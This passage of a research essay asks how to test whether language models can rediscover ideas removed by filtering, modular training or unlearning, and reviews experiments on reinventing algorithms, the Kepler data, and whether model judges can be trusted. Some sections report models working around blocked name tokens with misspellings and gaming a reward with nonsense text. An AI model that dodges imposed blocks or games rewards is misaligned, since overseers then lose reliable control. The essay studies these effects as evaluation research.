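The biology did seem to be mostly gone. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 350 steps after either masking or the stricter filter, but only 50 after RMU. But the masked model improved unusually fast at first, and the researchers think some of its biology may have been easier to recover than the rest.

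Testers could find out whether paraphrases behave like the Spanish stories by labelling the forum posts about updateless decision theory and leaving Meacham's paper and similar academic work unlabelled. They would then delete the reserved part and check whether the model could still explain cohesive decision theory. The model would have to be large enough to learn the theory in the first place, which probably rules out the sizes that Shilov and colleagues used.

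### Modules that testers can switch off

Reserving a region for one target still means a training run for each target. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, avoid this by giving each target its own small module in every layer, next to a large core that is always on. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if that component is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module are both on. Training on these papers always updates the module, but updates the core only part of the time. During general training, the researchers sometimes switch on a random module so that the core works with or without it.

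Their main experiment used models with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With the unwanted modules off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered data. Training it took a fifth of the compute needed to train a separate filtered model for each of the five configurations they wanted. They then labelled only half of the training data. On the switched-off subjects, their model did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. This suggests that absorption also happens in a more realistic corpus than children's stories, although the labels again covered whole subjects.

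The researchers also trained a small model on stories with up to 20 removable topics. The topics stayed separate, though the model retained slightly more of the switched-off topics as the number of topics grew. Testers could give each of twenty target ideas its own module and switch off one at a time. They could also switch a module back on to check that their question gets the model to state the idea when the model knows it.

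That check works only if the module has learned the idea properly. Even before the deletion, Shilov and colleagues' strictest masking left the model only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. A looser version raised this to 70%, but more biology knowledge then survived the deletion. Roland and colleagues make a similar compromise by letting labelled texts update the core some of the time. For a rediscovery test, it would be safer to block those updates and accept a weaker module.

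Many modern language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many separate components, or "experts", in a layer. This separation alone does not make an idea removable. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that popular models from the DeepSeek and Qwen series spread the material to be removed over several experts. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model of up to 37 billion weights whose experts were trained separately on different datasets, so users can leave out an expert without further training. Leaving out an expert would help little with unlabelled paraphrases of the idea, because any in the public data would train the general expert.

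*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) combines extra experts with selective gradient masking. In a model without post-training, deleting those experts and then lightly applying RMU removed about as much hazardous knowledge as the strongest unlearning methods. The need for RMU complicates a rediscovery test because RMU disrupts the model's processing of the topic it will have to reason about.

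Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would preserve the separation between modules. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports good results from post-training the full model and deleting the experts afterwards. But if post-training teaches the model to reason while it still has access to the target idea, the rest of its weights could learn habits that depend on that idea. Testers would do better to switch off the idea's module before post-training.

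### How small a target has anyone removed?

The experiments have mostly removed whole languages or subjects. The table compares the share of the training text that these made up with the share in the invented example, where 20,000 of 5 billion documents state the target idea.

| Experiment | Weights | Target | Approximate share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 100 million | Korean | 50% |
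| Cloud and colleagues | 28 million | Stories about trees and forests | 20% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 3.7% |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | One technical subject | 0.25% |
| Invented example | — | One philosophical idea | 0.0004% |

Roland and colleagues got results close to those of filtering with 5 billion weights, but they trained only one model of each kind at that size, and one result at that size did not fit the trend. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments with gradient routing on larger models, with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, but the targets were unwanted behaviours rather than ideas.

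A single fact is the closest thing to a single idea. According to Roland and colleagues, another 2026 paper, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, isolates many individual facts in a model of one size. This suggests that the target for removal can be small, although facts are easier to label than arguments.

Most of these researchers judge removal by how badly the model predicts text about the target, which would work poorly if the target were an argument. In Roland and colleagues' story experiment, the filtered models predicted stories about the missing topics as well as an ordinary model that had completed 78% of its training, because they had learned most of the words and grammar from other stories. A model that had never encountered updateless decision theory could likewise predict most of an essay about it from ordinary English and game theory. Only a few sentences might depend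 on the idea itself, so testers would have to check the model's predictions there, such as whether it predicts that the agent will pay after the coin lands tails.

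## What happened when models had to reinvent algorithms they had unlearned?

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran an experiment close to the one Yang proposed. They made three language models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, and then gave the models programming problems that call for the missing algorithm. Without hints, the models between them recovered 11 of the 20. These results don't directly measure how inventive the models are, because the unlearning may have left knowledge of the algorithm in the weights and may also have trained the models to avoid the right answers.

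The researchers described the April 2026 version of *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* as a loose adaptation of Hassabis's test. The latest version uses Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which have 4 billion weights each, and Google's Gemma-4-12B, which has 12 billion. Gemma and Qwen3-4B-Thinking write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct answers more directly.

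### Training a model to forget an algorithm

For each algorithm, the researchers collected about 3,000 examples of the model replying that it didn't know the algorithm. To get these replies in the model's own style, they replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, so that the model would reply that the name was unfamiliar. They then put the real name back and fine-tuned the model on the edited examples.

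Next came reinforcement learning on 40 to 60 questions. Some named the algorithm and asked about it. Others described a problem and asked how to solve it, such as how to find the shortest path through a network when no link has a negative length. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave an answer a reward of 1 if it was readable and disclosed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

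advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers receive the reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The four rewarded answers get an advantage of 1.73 and become more likely, while the other twelve get −0.58 and become less likely. If none of the 16 answers receives the reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. This was usually the case at the start, so the researchers had to fine-tune on refusals first.

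The reward required readable answers because a model can avoid revealing an algorithm by writing nonsense. Zhao and colleagues describe one answer that jumbled together Quranic verses, acne medication and tsetse flies. To keep the model from learning only to open with a refusal, they started each answer with "Okay, I remember it:" and let the model continue. About 20,000 ordinary examples from coding and mathematics questions helped protect the model's other abilities.

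To measure forgetting, the researchers used about 50 test questions per algorithm and had a judge model check the reasoning as well as the final answer. On average, the share of responses that revealed no knowledge of the algorithm was 96.0% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 94.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 90.0% for Gemma. Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding shortest paths, had the lowest rate. But the judge also counted a response as forgetting if it contained too little information to decide, and the multiple-choice questions included the option "I am not sure", so a model that had only learned to say it didn't know would score very well.

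Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning doesn't guarantee complete removal. In the April version, they tested their results with Lee and colleagues' distillation method, which damages a copy of the unlearned model and then trains it to imitate the undamaged one. The distilled Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered the same five of ten algorithms as before. However, they set α, which controls the amount of damage, to only 0.1. The copy therefore started with the unlearned model's weights scaled to 90%, plus a little noise, so much of any hidden knowledge could have survived. A relearning test would be more informative, and others could run one because the researchers have published their code.

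### The programming tasks

The researchers wrote eight versions of a programming problem for each algorithm and gave every model 128 attempts at each hint level. In each attempt, the model had up to 20 rounds to reason, run Python code and submit a program. The program had to produce the right outputs and take at most a tenth of a second longer than the researchers' own implementation of the target algorithm, which ruled out most slower methods.

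After a failed submission, the unlearned model also served as a "verifier", which received the problem and the failed program and had to explain what was wrong without mentioning the correct solution. The researchers added this step because models that got no comments tended to write less in each round and eventually give up, a pattern they call "thought collapse". In one run without comments, a model concluded that the required speed must be a mistake in the question and resubmitted the same slow program.

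In the April version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 9.5% of attempts on average without comments, 21.8% with its own comments, and 34.8% with comments from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 had knowledge of the target algorithms, so its comments could have steered Qwen even if they never stated the answer. Yet they added only one algorithm to the list of those recovered, at a success rate of 1.6%, so comments mostly helped Qwen complete algorithms it could already find.

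Some programs passed the tests without being correct, so the researchers also read every accepted submission. One task was to find the item that makes up more than half of a long list while storing almost nothing. The target was the Boyer–Moore majority vote, which keeps one candidate and a counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't, and at zero the next item becomes the candidate. Gemma submitted a program that looked at up to 64 positions in the list and counted how often the item at each one occurred. If the positions had been random, the chance of missing the majority item every time would have been less than one in 2^64. But the program always used the same sequence of positions, so someone could write a list that made it fail, and the researchers rejected it.

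They were right to reject it under the task's rules, which asked for an algorithm that works in the worst case, but it was still a clever idea. A rediscovery test checks for one known advance, so it can give a model no credit for finding a different approach that is nearly as good.

### Which algorithms came back?

The table shows the average success rate over all 20 algorithms. The general hint suggests an approach, and the detailed hint explains the algorithm step by step.

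| Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, detailed hint | Original, detailed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 44.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

The models were much better at recovering easier algorithms. The researchers took difficulty ratings from Luogu, a competitive programming site that sorts problems into eight levels. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms at levels 2 and 3 without a hint, all except the majority vote. No model recovered any of the six at levels 4 to 7, or either of the two algorithms without a rating.

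A model that scored zero in 128 attempts could still be capable of success. If its true success rate were 2.3%, it would fail 128 independent attempts about one time in twenty. But longer attempts would probably not have helped much. Given 128 attempts per algorithm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking found every algorithm it recovered in the first round of at least one attempt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that success depends heavily on the direction a model takes at the start, and that later rounds mostly refine it. If so, many short attempts would be better than a few long ones for finding new algorithms.

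With the detailed hints, the unlearned models performed nearly as well as the originals on average, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct did slightly better than before unlearning. The other two models each solved all 20 tasks at least once with these hints. This suggests that unlearning left most of their general programming ability intact.

### Dijkstra and Strassen

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest distance from one point in a network to all the others. In the example given with the task, point 1 has a link of length 10 to point 2 and a link of length 5 to point 3. Point 3 has links of length 2 to point 2 and 9 to point 5, and point 2 has a link of length 1 to point 4. The algorithm repeatedly picks the nearest point that it hasn't dealt with yet:

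1. Point 3 is nearest to the start, at 5. Going through it reduces the distance to point 2 from 10 to 7 and puts point 5 at 14.
2. Point 2 is now nearest, at 7. Going through it puts point 4 at 8.
3. Points 4 and 5 follow, and neither offers a shorter route to anything.

Picking the nearest point is safe because no link has a negative length, so a detour through a more distant point can't be shorter. Without a hint, the unlearned models found this method in 55.5% of attempts for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8.6% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 88.3% for Gemma.

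In one successful run, Qwen3-4B-Thinking first submitted a program that treated every link as having length 1, then one that used Bellman–Ford, an older and slower method. In the fourth round it came up with scanning all the remaining points for the nearest one, and that program passed. In a failed run, the same model considered handling points in order of distance but dropped the idea because "that's for Prim's algorithm". Prim's algorithm joins all the points in a network using the least total length of link. Like the unlearned algorithm, it adds the nearest remaining point at each step, but it measures distance from the nearest point already joined instead of from the start. The model had therefore kept a close relative of the algorithm it was supposed to reinvent, which should make recovery much easier, though in this run the resemblance led it to reject a useful idea.

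Gemma did better on this task after unlearning than before, when it succeeded in only 52.3% of attempts. The original model probably ran out of time in some attempts because it submitted the usual version of Dijkstra's algorithm, which uses a heap, a data structure for finding the smallest item quickly. On a network with very many links, that version is slower than the simple scan the task calls for. Consistent with this, the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct's success rate rose from 2.3% to 89.8% with the general hint to pick the nearest unvisited point at each step.

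Strassen's algorithm is a faster way to multiply two large square tables of numbers, or matrices. Divide each matrix into four quarters, A₁₁ to A₂₂ and B₁₁ to B₂₂. The ordinary method needs eight multiplications of quarters, and Strassen found a way to do it with seven. For example, the top-right quarter of the answer should be A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. Strassen gets it by adding two of his seven products:

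A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂ = A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂

The two unwanted A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel. Computing one quarter this way still takes two multiplications, but some of the products can be reused in other quarters. The quarters are themselves matrices, so the algorithm can apply the same trick to them. After five rounds of division, it needs 7⁵ = 16,807 small multiplications instead of 8⁵ = 32,768. No obvious series of small improvements leads to this method, because six of the right products are of little use without the seventh.

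None of the unlearned models found Strassen's algorithm without a detailed hint, even though the task specified a running time that grows as n^(log₂ 7). A method that divides matrices into quarters and uses *k* multiplications runs in time n^(log₂ *k*) when *k* is more than four, so the required running time is a strong clue, for a knowledgeable reader, to look for a method with seven multiplications. The two Qwen models had also failed every attempt without a hint before unlearning, so only Gemma's fall from 60.9% to zero could be due to unlearning.

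The general hints vary widely in how much they reveal. The one for Dijkstra's algorithm describes nearly the whole method, while the one for Strassen's contains only the instruction to divide the matrices and use fewer than eight multiplications. The detailed hint for Strassen's lists all seven products and how to combine them, so success with it shows that the model can turn written steps into code. With that hint, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 25.0% of attempts, Gemma in 88.3% and Qwen3-4B-Instruct in none.

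### How the conclusion changed

The April version covered 10 algorithms and used Mistral's Ministral-3-14B instead of Gemma. According to its summary, Qwen3-4B-Thinking "successfully reinvents 50% of the algorithms with no hint". The researchers took the results as evidence that models can invent beyond what they remember, although the models struggled with counterintuitive leaps. They also reported that, with the detailed hint, the model reinvented Strassen's algorithm after further reinforcement learning on the test problem itself.

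The latest summary instead emphasises that models fail to recover nearly half the algorithms, and concludes that current systems have limited ability to innovate in this way. The results without hints hardly changed. Qwen3-4B-Thinking again recovered half the algorithms, now 10 of 20, including the same five of the original ten. The researchers mainly became more cautious about what a success proves. They now mostly write "recover" instead of "reinvent", and they added an experiment that shows how much the models rely on memory.

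Between versions, the success rates for individual algorithms changed much more than the list of recovered algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's rate on Dijkstra's algorithm rose from 22.7% to 55.5%, while its rate on Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others, fell from 64.8% to 37.5%. In the latest version, the researchers ran the unlearning only once for each model and algorithm, so they can't say how much the rates would vary between runs. The list of recovered algorithms looks fairly reliable, but a 20-point difference between two algorithms may mean little.

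### Blocking the names

In the added experiment, the researchers stopped the models from writing the names of algorithms without changing their weights. At each step, they set the scores of the blocked tokens to minus infinity, so the model could never choose them.

The models soon found ways around this. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking could no longer write "Dijkstra", it wrote "Dijsktra" and then "DJikstra". So the researchers collected tokens to block in up to three rounds. The final list for this model and task had 42 tokens, including the beginnings of misspellings and of other algorithms' names, such as "Floyd" and "Bellman", and some single capital letters.

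| Model | Success rate, names allowed | Success rate, names blocked | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 21% |

The summary's figure of 19–39% is the relative fall in success rates, which is 18 to 31 percentage points. Blocking tokens also reduced general performance, lowering accuracy by an average of 3.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 6.0 points on AIME25, a mathematics competition. Gemma-4-12B lost almost 15 points on AIME25, so part of its trouble with the algorithms may have come from this general decline. But Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on the algorithms fell by 18 points even though it lost only 0.2 points on AIME25 and 3.1 on LiveCodeBench.

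Since the weights hadn't changed, the models still had all their knowledge of the algorithms. A name seems to work as a cue because, once a model has written "the Stoer–Wagner algorithm", its text can follow the many explanations and programs that contained that name in training. The Stoer–Wagner algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total strength whose removal splits a network in two. With names blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's first program only checked cuts that separate a single point from the rest, which gives the wrong answer for two dense clusters joined by one weak link. The model's success rate on this task fell from 69.5% to zero.

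Larger models depended on names less. With names blocked, both solved all 20 tasks at least once, and they solved the Strassen task in 37.5% and 43.8% of attempts. The experiment can't show whether they worked the algorithms out or remembered them without the names. Zhao and colleagues did not apply unlearning to these models, so their main results come only from models that are tiny by 2026 standards.

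### Damage, lost cues or missing ability?

A model that has unlearned an algorithm could fail the test because the unlearning damaged its reasoning, because it lost a cue to something it still knows, or because it can't invent the algorithm. Comparing one model's success rates under different conditions helps separate these explanations. The table gives the rates for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Manacher's algorithm finds the longest stretch of text that reads the same backwards.

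| Algorithm | Original | Names blocked | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, detailed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 100.0% | 93.0% | 55.5% | 85.9% |
| Majority vote | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Prim | 99.2% | 57.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Manacher | 94.5% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 31.2% |
| Stoer–Wagner | 69.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% |

General damage to the model explains little of this. In the April version, unlearning lowered this model's average score from 55.2% to 50.3% on LiveCodeBench and from 81.3% to 77.0% on AIME25. Those losses are too small to explain a fall from 96% to zero on the majority vote. The unlearned model also wrote the program correctly every time it had the detailed hint.

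Lost cues could explain the failure on Stoer–Wagner, where blocking names alone reduced success to zero. But the model solved the majority vote and Knuth–Morris–Pratt, the search algorithm that Yang suggested for a pilot, almost every time without their names, so lost cues can't explain why it failed on them after unlearning. Unlearning must have done something more in those cases, and may have removed the knowledge and left a model that can't reinvent it, which is what the experiment is meant to detect.

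But the training may also have taught the model to avoid the algorithm. The forget set included questions that describe a problem and ask for a method, and the model was rewarded only if its answer did not disclose the target. The judge was told to withhold the reward even for a "fresh derivation". So the researchers discouraged the model from reasoning from the problem to the algorithm, then tested whether it could. They tried to limit this effect by keeping the programming tasks out of the unlearning data, and they point out that hints restore much of the models' performance. This is good evidence that a model can still write the code, but much weaker evidence that it can still think of the method, because a detailed hint supplies the method.

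Even with a detailed hint, the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking did far worse than the original on some harder algorithms. On Manacher's algorithm, it scored 31.2% and the original scored 99.2%. The unlearned model may have been avoiding the algorithm, but ordinary forgetting would also explain the gap, because the original could ignore the hint and write the program from memory.

Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as an approximate upper bound on what the models could invent. They reason that leftover knowledge can only help, so a model that had never seen an algorithm should do no better than one that had unlearned it. This holds only if unlearning doesn't also make the algorithm harder to find. A model that had never seen the algorithm would have no leftover knowledge of it, but also no trained aversion to it, so it might do better than the unlearned model on some tasks and worse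 on others.

Testers could measure the aversion separately by choosing a programming problem that was published after the model's training data ends and that the model can solve by reasoning. They would then run the same unlearning procedure on the model, using questions about that problem. The model would have no stored solution to forget, so if it then solved the problem less often, the procedure itself must have made it worse at reasoning to the solution.

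A forget set for updateless decision theory could create the same aversion if it included questions that describe counterfactual mugging and ask what to do. Testers could avoid this by using only questions that mention the theory by name, but the model might then recall the updateless answer to the puzzle instead of working it out.

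## How could rediscovery be told apart from recall?

A model may produce the removed idea by recalling it, or fail to produce it because the removal damaged the model. Testers can rarely rule out either possibility, but they can estimate how likely each is and work out how much a result should change their minds.

### What a success or a failure proves

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose a model is either able or unable to make advances of a certain difficulty. After a perfectly clean removal, an able model finds the target idea 40% of the time, and an unable one finds it by luck 2% of the time. A success is 20 times as likely from an able model (0.40 ÷ 0.02), so it multiplies the odds that the model is able by 20. Testers who started at even odds should be about 95% confident that the model is able after one success.

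The testers learn much less from a failure. An able model fails 60% of the time and an unable one 98% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds that the model is able by 0.60 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.61. That should lower the testers' estimate that the model is able from 50% to 38%. Yang writes that "success implies constructive generation, while failure implies dependence on stored fragments", but failure would not imply that even if the idea had been removed perfectly, because able people miss most discoveries and an able model could easily miss this one.

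Now suppose the removal is imperfect, and any model has an independent 30% chance of recalling the idea. A model fails only if it neither recalls the idea nor works it out. An able model therefore fails 0.7 × 0.60 = 42% of the time and succeeds 58% of the time. An unable model fails 0.7 × 0.98 = 68.6% of the time and succeeds 31.4% of the time. An able model is now less than twice as likely to succeed as an unable one, so a success is weaker evidence of ability. A failure is exactly as strong evidence against ability as before, because the 0.7 cancels and 0.42 ÷ 0.686 equals 0.60 ÷ 0.98.

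Damage from the removal makes a failure less informative. Suppose the removal leaks nothing but halves the original success rates, to 20% for a model with the ability and 1% for a model without it. A success still favours ability by 20 to 1. A failure multiplies the odds of ability by only 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or 0.81, so testers who began with even odds would still see a 45% chance that the model has the ability.

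| Removal | Able model succeeds | Unable model succeeds | A success multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.61 |
| 30% chance of recall | 58% | 31.4% | 1.8 | 0.61 |
| Damage halves success | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Both | 44% | 30.7% | 1.4 | 0.81 |

If the idea is still in a model's weights, the model can recall it in attempt after attempt, so even a hundred successes may all come from recall. Testing many ideas is therefore better than giving the model many attempts at one. If the chance of recall were 30% for each of ten unrelated ideas, six successes would favour the view that the model can rediscover ideas by about 5.6 to 1. But this assumes the testers know the chance of recall. If it were really 60%, a model that couldn't rediscover anything would also find about six of the ten. Testers therefore need controls that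 measure how much of an idea remains after removal and how much the removal damages the model.

### Measuring leaks and damage

The most direct control is to give the same problem to a small unlearned model and a clean reference model of the same size. The unlearned model is probably recalling the idea if it succeeds more often than the clean one, and has probably been damaged by unlearning if it succeeds less often. Equal scores would not be conclusive, because recall and damage could cancel each other out.

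Zhao and colleagues considered training clean models for their algorithm tests but thought it would be too expensive, so they suggest it for future work. Lee and colleagues did train small clean models to check unlearning, but they compared how quickly the models relearned a language or arithmetic, not whether they could rediscover anything. A small model could not invent updateless decision theory, so testers using small models would have to run the comparison on an easier idea and hope that the removal method behaves similarly on a harder one.

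A relearning test can show whether a model retains traces of the idea by comparing it with a model that never saw the idea. Deeb and Roger made this comparison with invented birth years. The test cannot show whether the model used those traces, since a model might retain some memory of the idea and still reason its way to it.

Testers who use filtering could estimate the effect of leaks by adding more of them. They would train several copies of a model on the filtered corpus, each with a different number of extra documents that state the idea. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model succeeds 30% of the time with no extra documents, 32% with ten and 34% with twenty. Every ten documents add about 2 percentage points. If the testers estimate that the filter missed twenty statements of the idea, those would explain about 4 of the original 30 points, but not the other 26.

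This estimate works only if the effect grows linearly with the number of added documents and those documents resemble the missed ones. Testers should therefore ask philosophers to write the additions in unfamiliar words, since a filter tends to miss statements worded that way. If even a hundred added documents made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might be unable to learn the idea from so few, or the corpus might already contain thousands like them. Shilov and colleagues ran a similar series of tests, varying how much Spanish they left unlabelled, but they measured how well the model predicted Spanish, which is much easier to learn from text than an argument is.

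Unlearning can also damage a model's general ability, which needs a separate check. Zhao and colleagues gave their unlearned models general tests in programming and mathematics, and some losses were much larger than the averages suggest. After Gemma-4-12B unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, a method for assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, its score on the mathematics competition AIME25 fell from 82.2% to 53.3%. After it unlearned a method for reversing a text-compression step, the score fell to 45.6%. Gemma never recovered either algorithm without a detailed hint. It might have failed anyway, but it had lost so much general ability that these failures are weak evidence about whether it could have invented the algorithms.

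A good score on such tests would not rule out damage to inventiveness, because a model can solve many exam problems with methods it already knows. A more direct check would use unrelated ideas that are about as hard to find as the target and too recent for any of the models to have read. Testers would pick problems that the original model solves about 40% of the time, then give them to the altered one. If its rate drops to 20%, that is the halving in the calculation above, and testers should give a failure to rediscover the target correspondingly less weight. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with blocked names would not help here, since it tests how much a model depends on a cue.

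### Disguising the problem

Testers can try to keep the model from noticing that an idea applies, instead of removing the idea from its training data. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha did this with Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. Kepler worked from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations, so a model could be given similar data and asked to find the pattern.

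Panchekha simulated thirty years of two planets moving around a star. Their orbits were similar to those of Earth and Mars, but changed slightly so that ChatGPT Pro could not recognise them from their periods. He recorded where the sun, the second planet and a pole star would appear in the first planet's sky, which gave about 15,000 observations, roughly ten times as precise as Tycho's. He removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from three probes in a "nanocircuit" experiment. He also told it that the underlying model was extremely simple and almost geometrical. He considered this hint fair because astronomers in Kepler's time had the same bias.

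In 67 minutes, the model tried circles and then a sum of two circles, which amounts to both planets moving in circles around the sun, but it never proposed elliptical orbits. Panchekha then told it that the answer was a sum of two ellipses seen through a spherical transformation. After another 41 minutes of checking, it concluded that the data supported this, although it could not reconstruct the transformation.

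Panchekha concludes that the task was solvable but too hard for the model. He also admits that he may have made it too hard by hiding the fact that the measurements were positions on a sphere. This is a serious weakness, because Kepler knew that he was looking at the sky and how astronomers measured positions in it. A disguise that removes such knowledge makes an able model more likely to fail, just as damage does. Testers could rerun the experiment with one extra sentence explaining that each pair of numbers gives a direction in space. If the model then found the ellipses, they would have to check whether it had recognised the planets.

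Researchers could also change the answer by simulating planets under an invented law of attraction. The model could not then copy the law from a textbook, but finding it would no longer mean rediscovering Kepler's.

Philosophical puzzles are harder to disguise than astronomical data. Von Korff's story of a traveller who meets a beggar or a god has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, so a model that knows the mugging could match the two step by step. Testers could hide the resemblance only by changing how the predictor's reward depends on what the agent would have done, but then the puzzle would no longer require the same theory. Disguise may therefore help to test an unaltered model on numerical data, but it is a poor substitute for removal when the idea to be rediscovered is an argument.

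### What the answer "pay" shows

A model's habitual answers can look like knowledge of a theory. The forum post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that models from early 2026 take one box in Newcomb's problem, answer 1/3 to Sleeping Beauty, and choose to smoke in a puzzle where smoking does no harm but is more common among people with a gene that causes cancer. Functional decision theory recommends both one-boxing and smoking, whereas causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes and evidential decision theory, on the usual reading, recommends not smoking. A model trained without any statement of updateless decision theory or its relatives, such as functional decision theory, could therefore still give many of the answers they recommend. Testers should record these answers before and after the removal.

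Training can also push the habits the other way. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a model each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Say each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a training batch where 70% of the copies cooperate, cooperators average 1.4 points and defectors 2.4. Reinforcement learning that rewards above-average scores will therefore favour defecting and the reasoning that led to it, even though the copies would all do better if they all cooperated than if they all defected. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports this shift in one model. If a model's developers trained it on such games, its failure to propose updateless decision theory might reflect that training more than a lack of ability.

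A prompt that includes counterfactual mugging reveals part of the discovery, and one that also asks for a theory that recommends paying reveals the answer to the puzzle. But leaving the puzzle out would make the task harder than Dai's, since he had read Nesov's post about it. Testers can use several prompts with increasing amounts of help and report the results separately.

### Who can grade the answer?

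Philosophy lacks the proof checkers and hidden test cases that Yang would use, but some questions in decision theory have correct answers that testers can prepare in advance. Epoch AI describes DTBench, a benchmark with 407 such multiple-choice questions about agents who face copies or predictors of themselves. A separate set of 130 questions covers attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Random guessing scores 40% on the 407 questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Strong models can evidently follow this kind of reasoning when they are given the question and the possible answers. A benchmark of this kind would be a good way to check whether removing an idea had damaged the model, but no answer key can list every way a model might word a new theory.

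Someone has to decide whether the model's proposal is the target idea. The best evidence on how well people make similar judgments comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 951 critiques of philosophical and related texts, and experts rated each one for strength, clarity, correctness and other qualities. As a check, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, two others scored some of them, and the group then met for seven to eight hours in total to discuss the differences.

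On a weighted scale where 0 means identical ratings, each rater's first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127. After the discussion, the differences were 0.058 to 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. The comparison slightly favors the experts, since the average includes their own final ratings. Still, the experts largely agreed. In one case, they agreed closely on how strong a critique was despite holding opposite views on its conclusion. This supports the hope that philosophers can grade an argument for updateless decision theory without first settling whether the theory is true.

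In one example, Claude Opus 4 gave a mistaken critique an overall score of 0.9 and called it devastating, while two experts gave it 0 and a third gave it 0.05. The text it criticizes claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which makes her moral beliefs true.

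Models have improved since then. On the 2026 index, which combines a larger version of this dataset with DTBench and a test of consistency, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6. Cooper and colleagues put the highest achievable score at about 91, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. It is still risky to let a model judge whether another model has made a discovery if it sometimes calls a bad argument devastating.

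A model used as a judge may also err towards accepting too much. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had Claude Opus 4.5 propose counterexamples to definitions of words such as "friend" and "game". The two researchers, three philosophy graduate students and Opus 4.5 itself then judged the same 60 counterexamples. The people accepted 32% on average and the model accepted 60%. Of the 108 individual human judgements that differed from the model's, 96 were rejections of counterexamples the model accepted. These figures imply that the model accepted about 47% of what a person had rejected, but rejected only about 12% of what a person had accepted.

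With a judge like that, a model that never found the idea might seem to succeed in nearly half its attempts. Checking a proposal against a known theory should be easier than judging a counterexample, so the error rate for rediscovery would probably be lower. But the human raters did not agree very well either. Pairs of them gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, while two people who each accepted a third at random would agree on about 56%.

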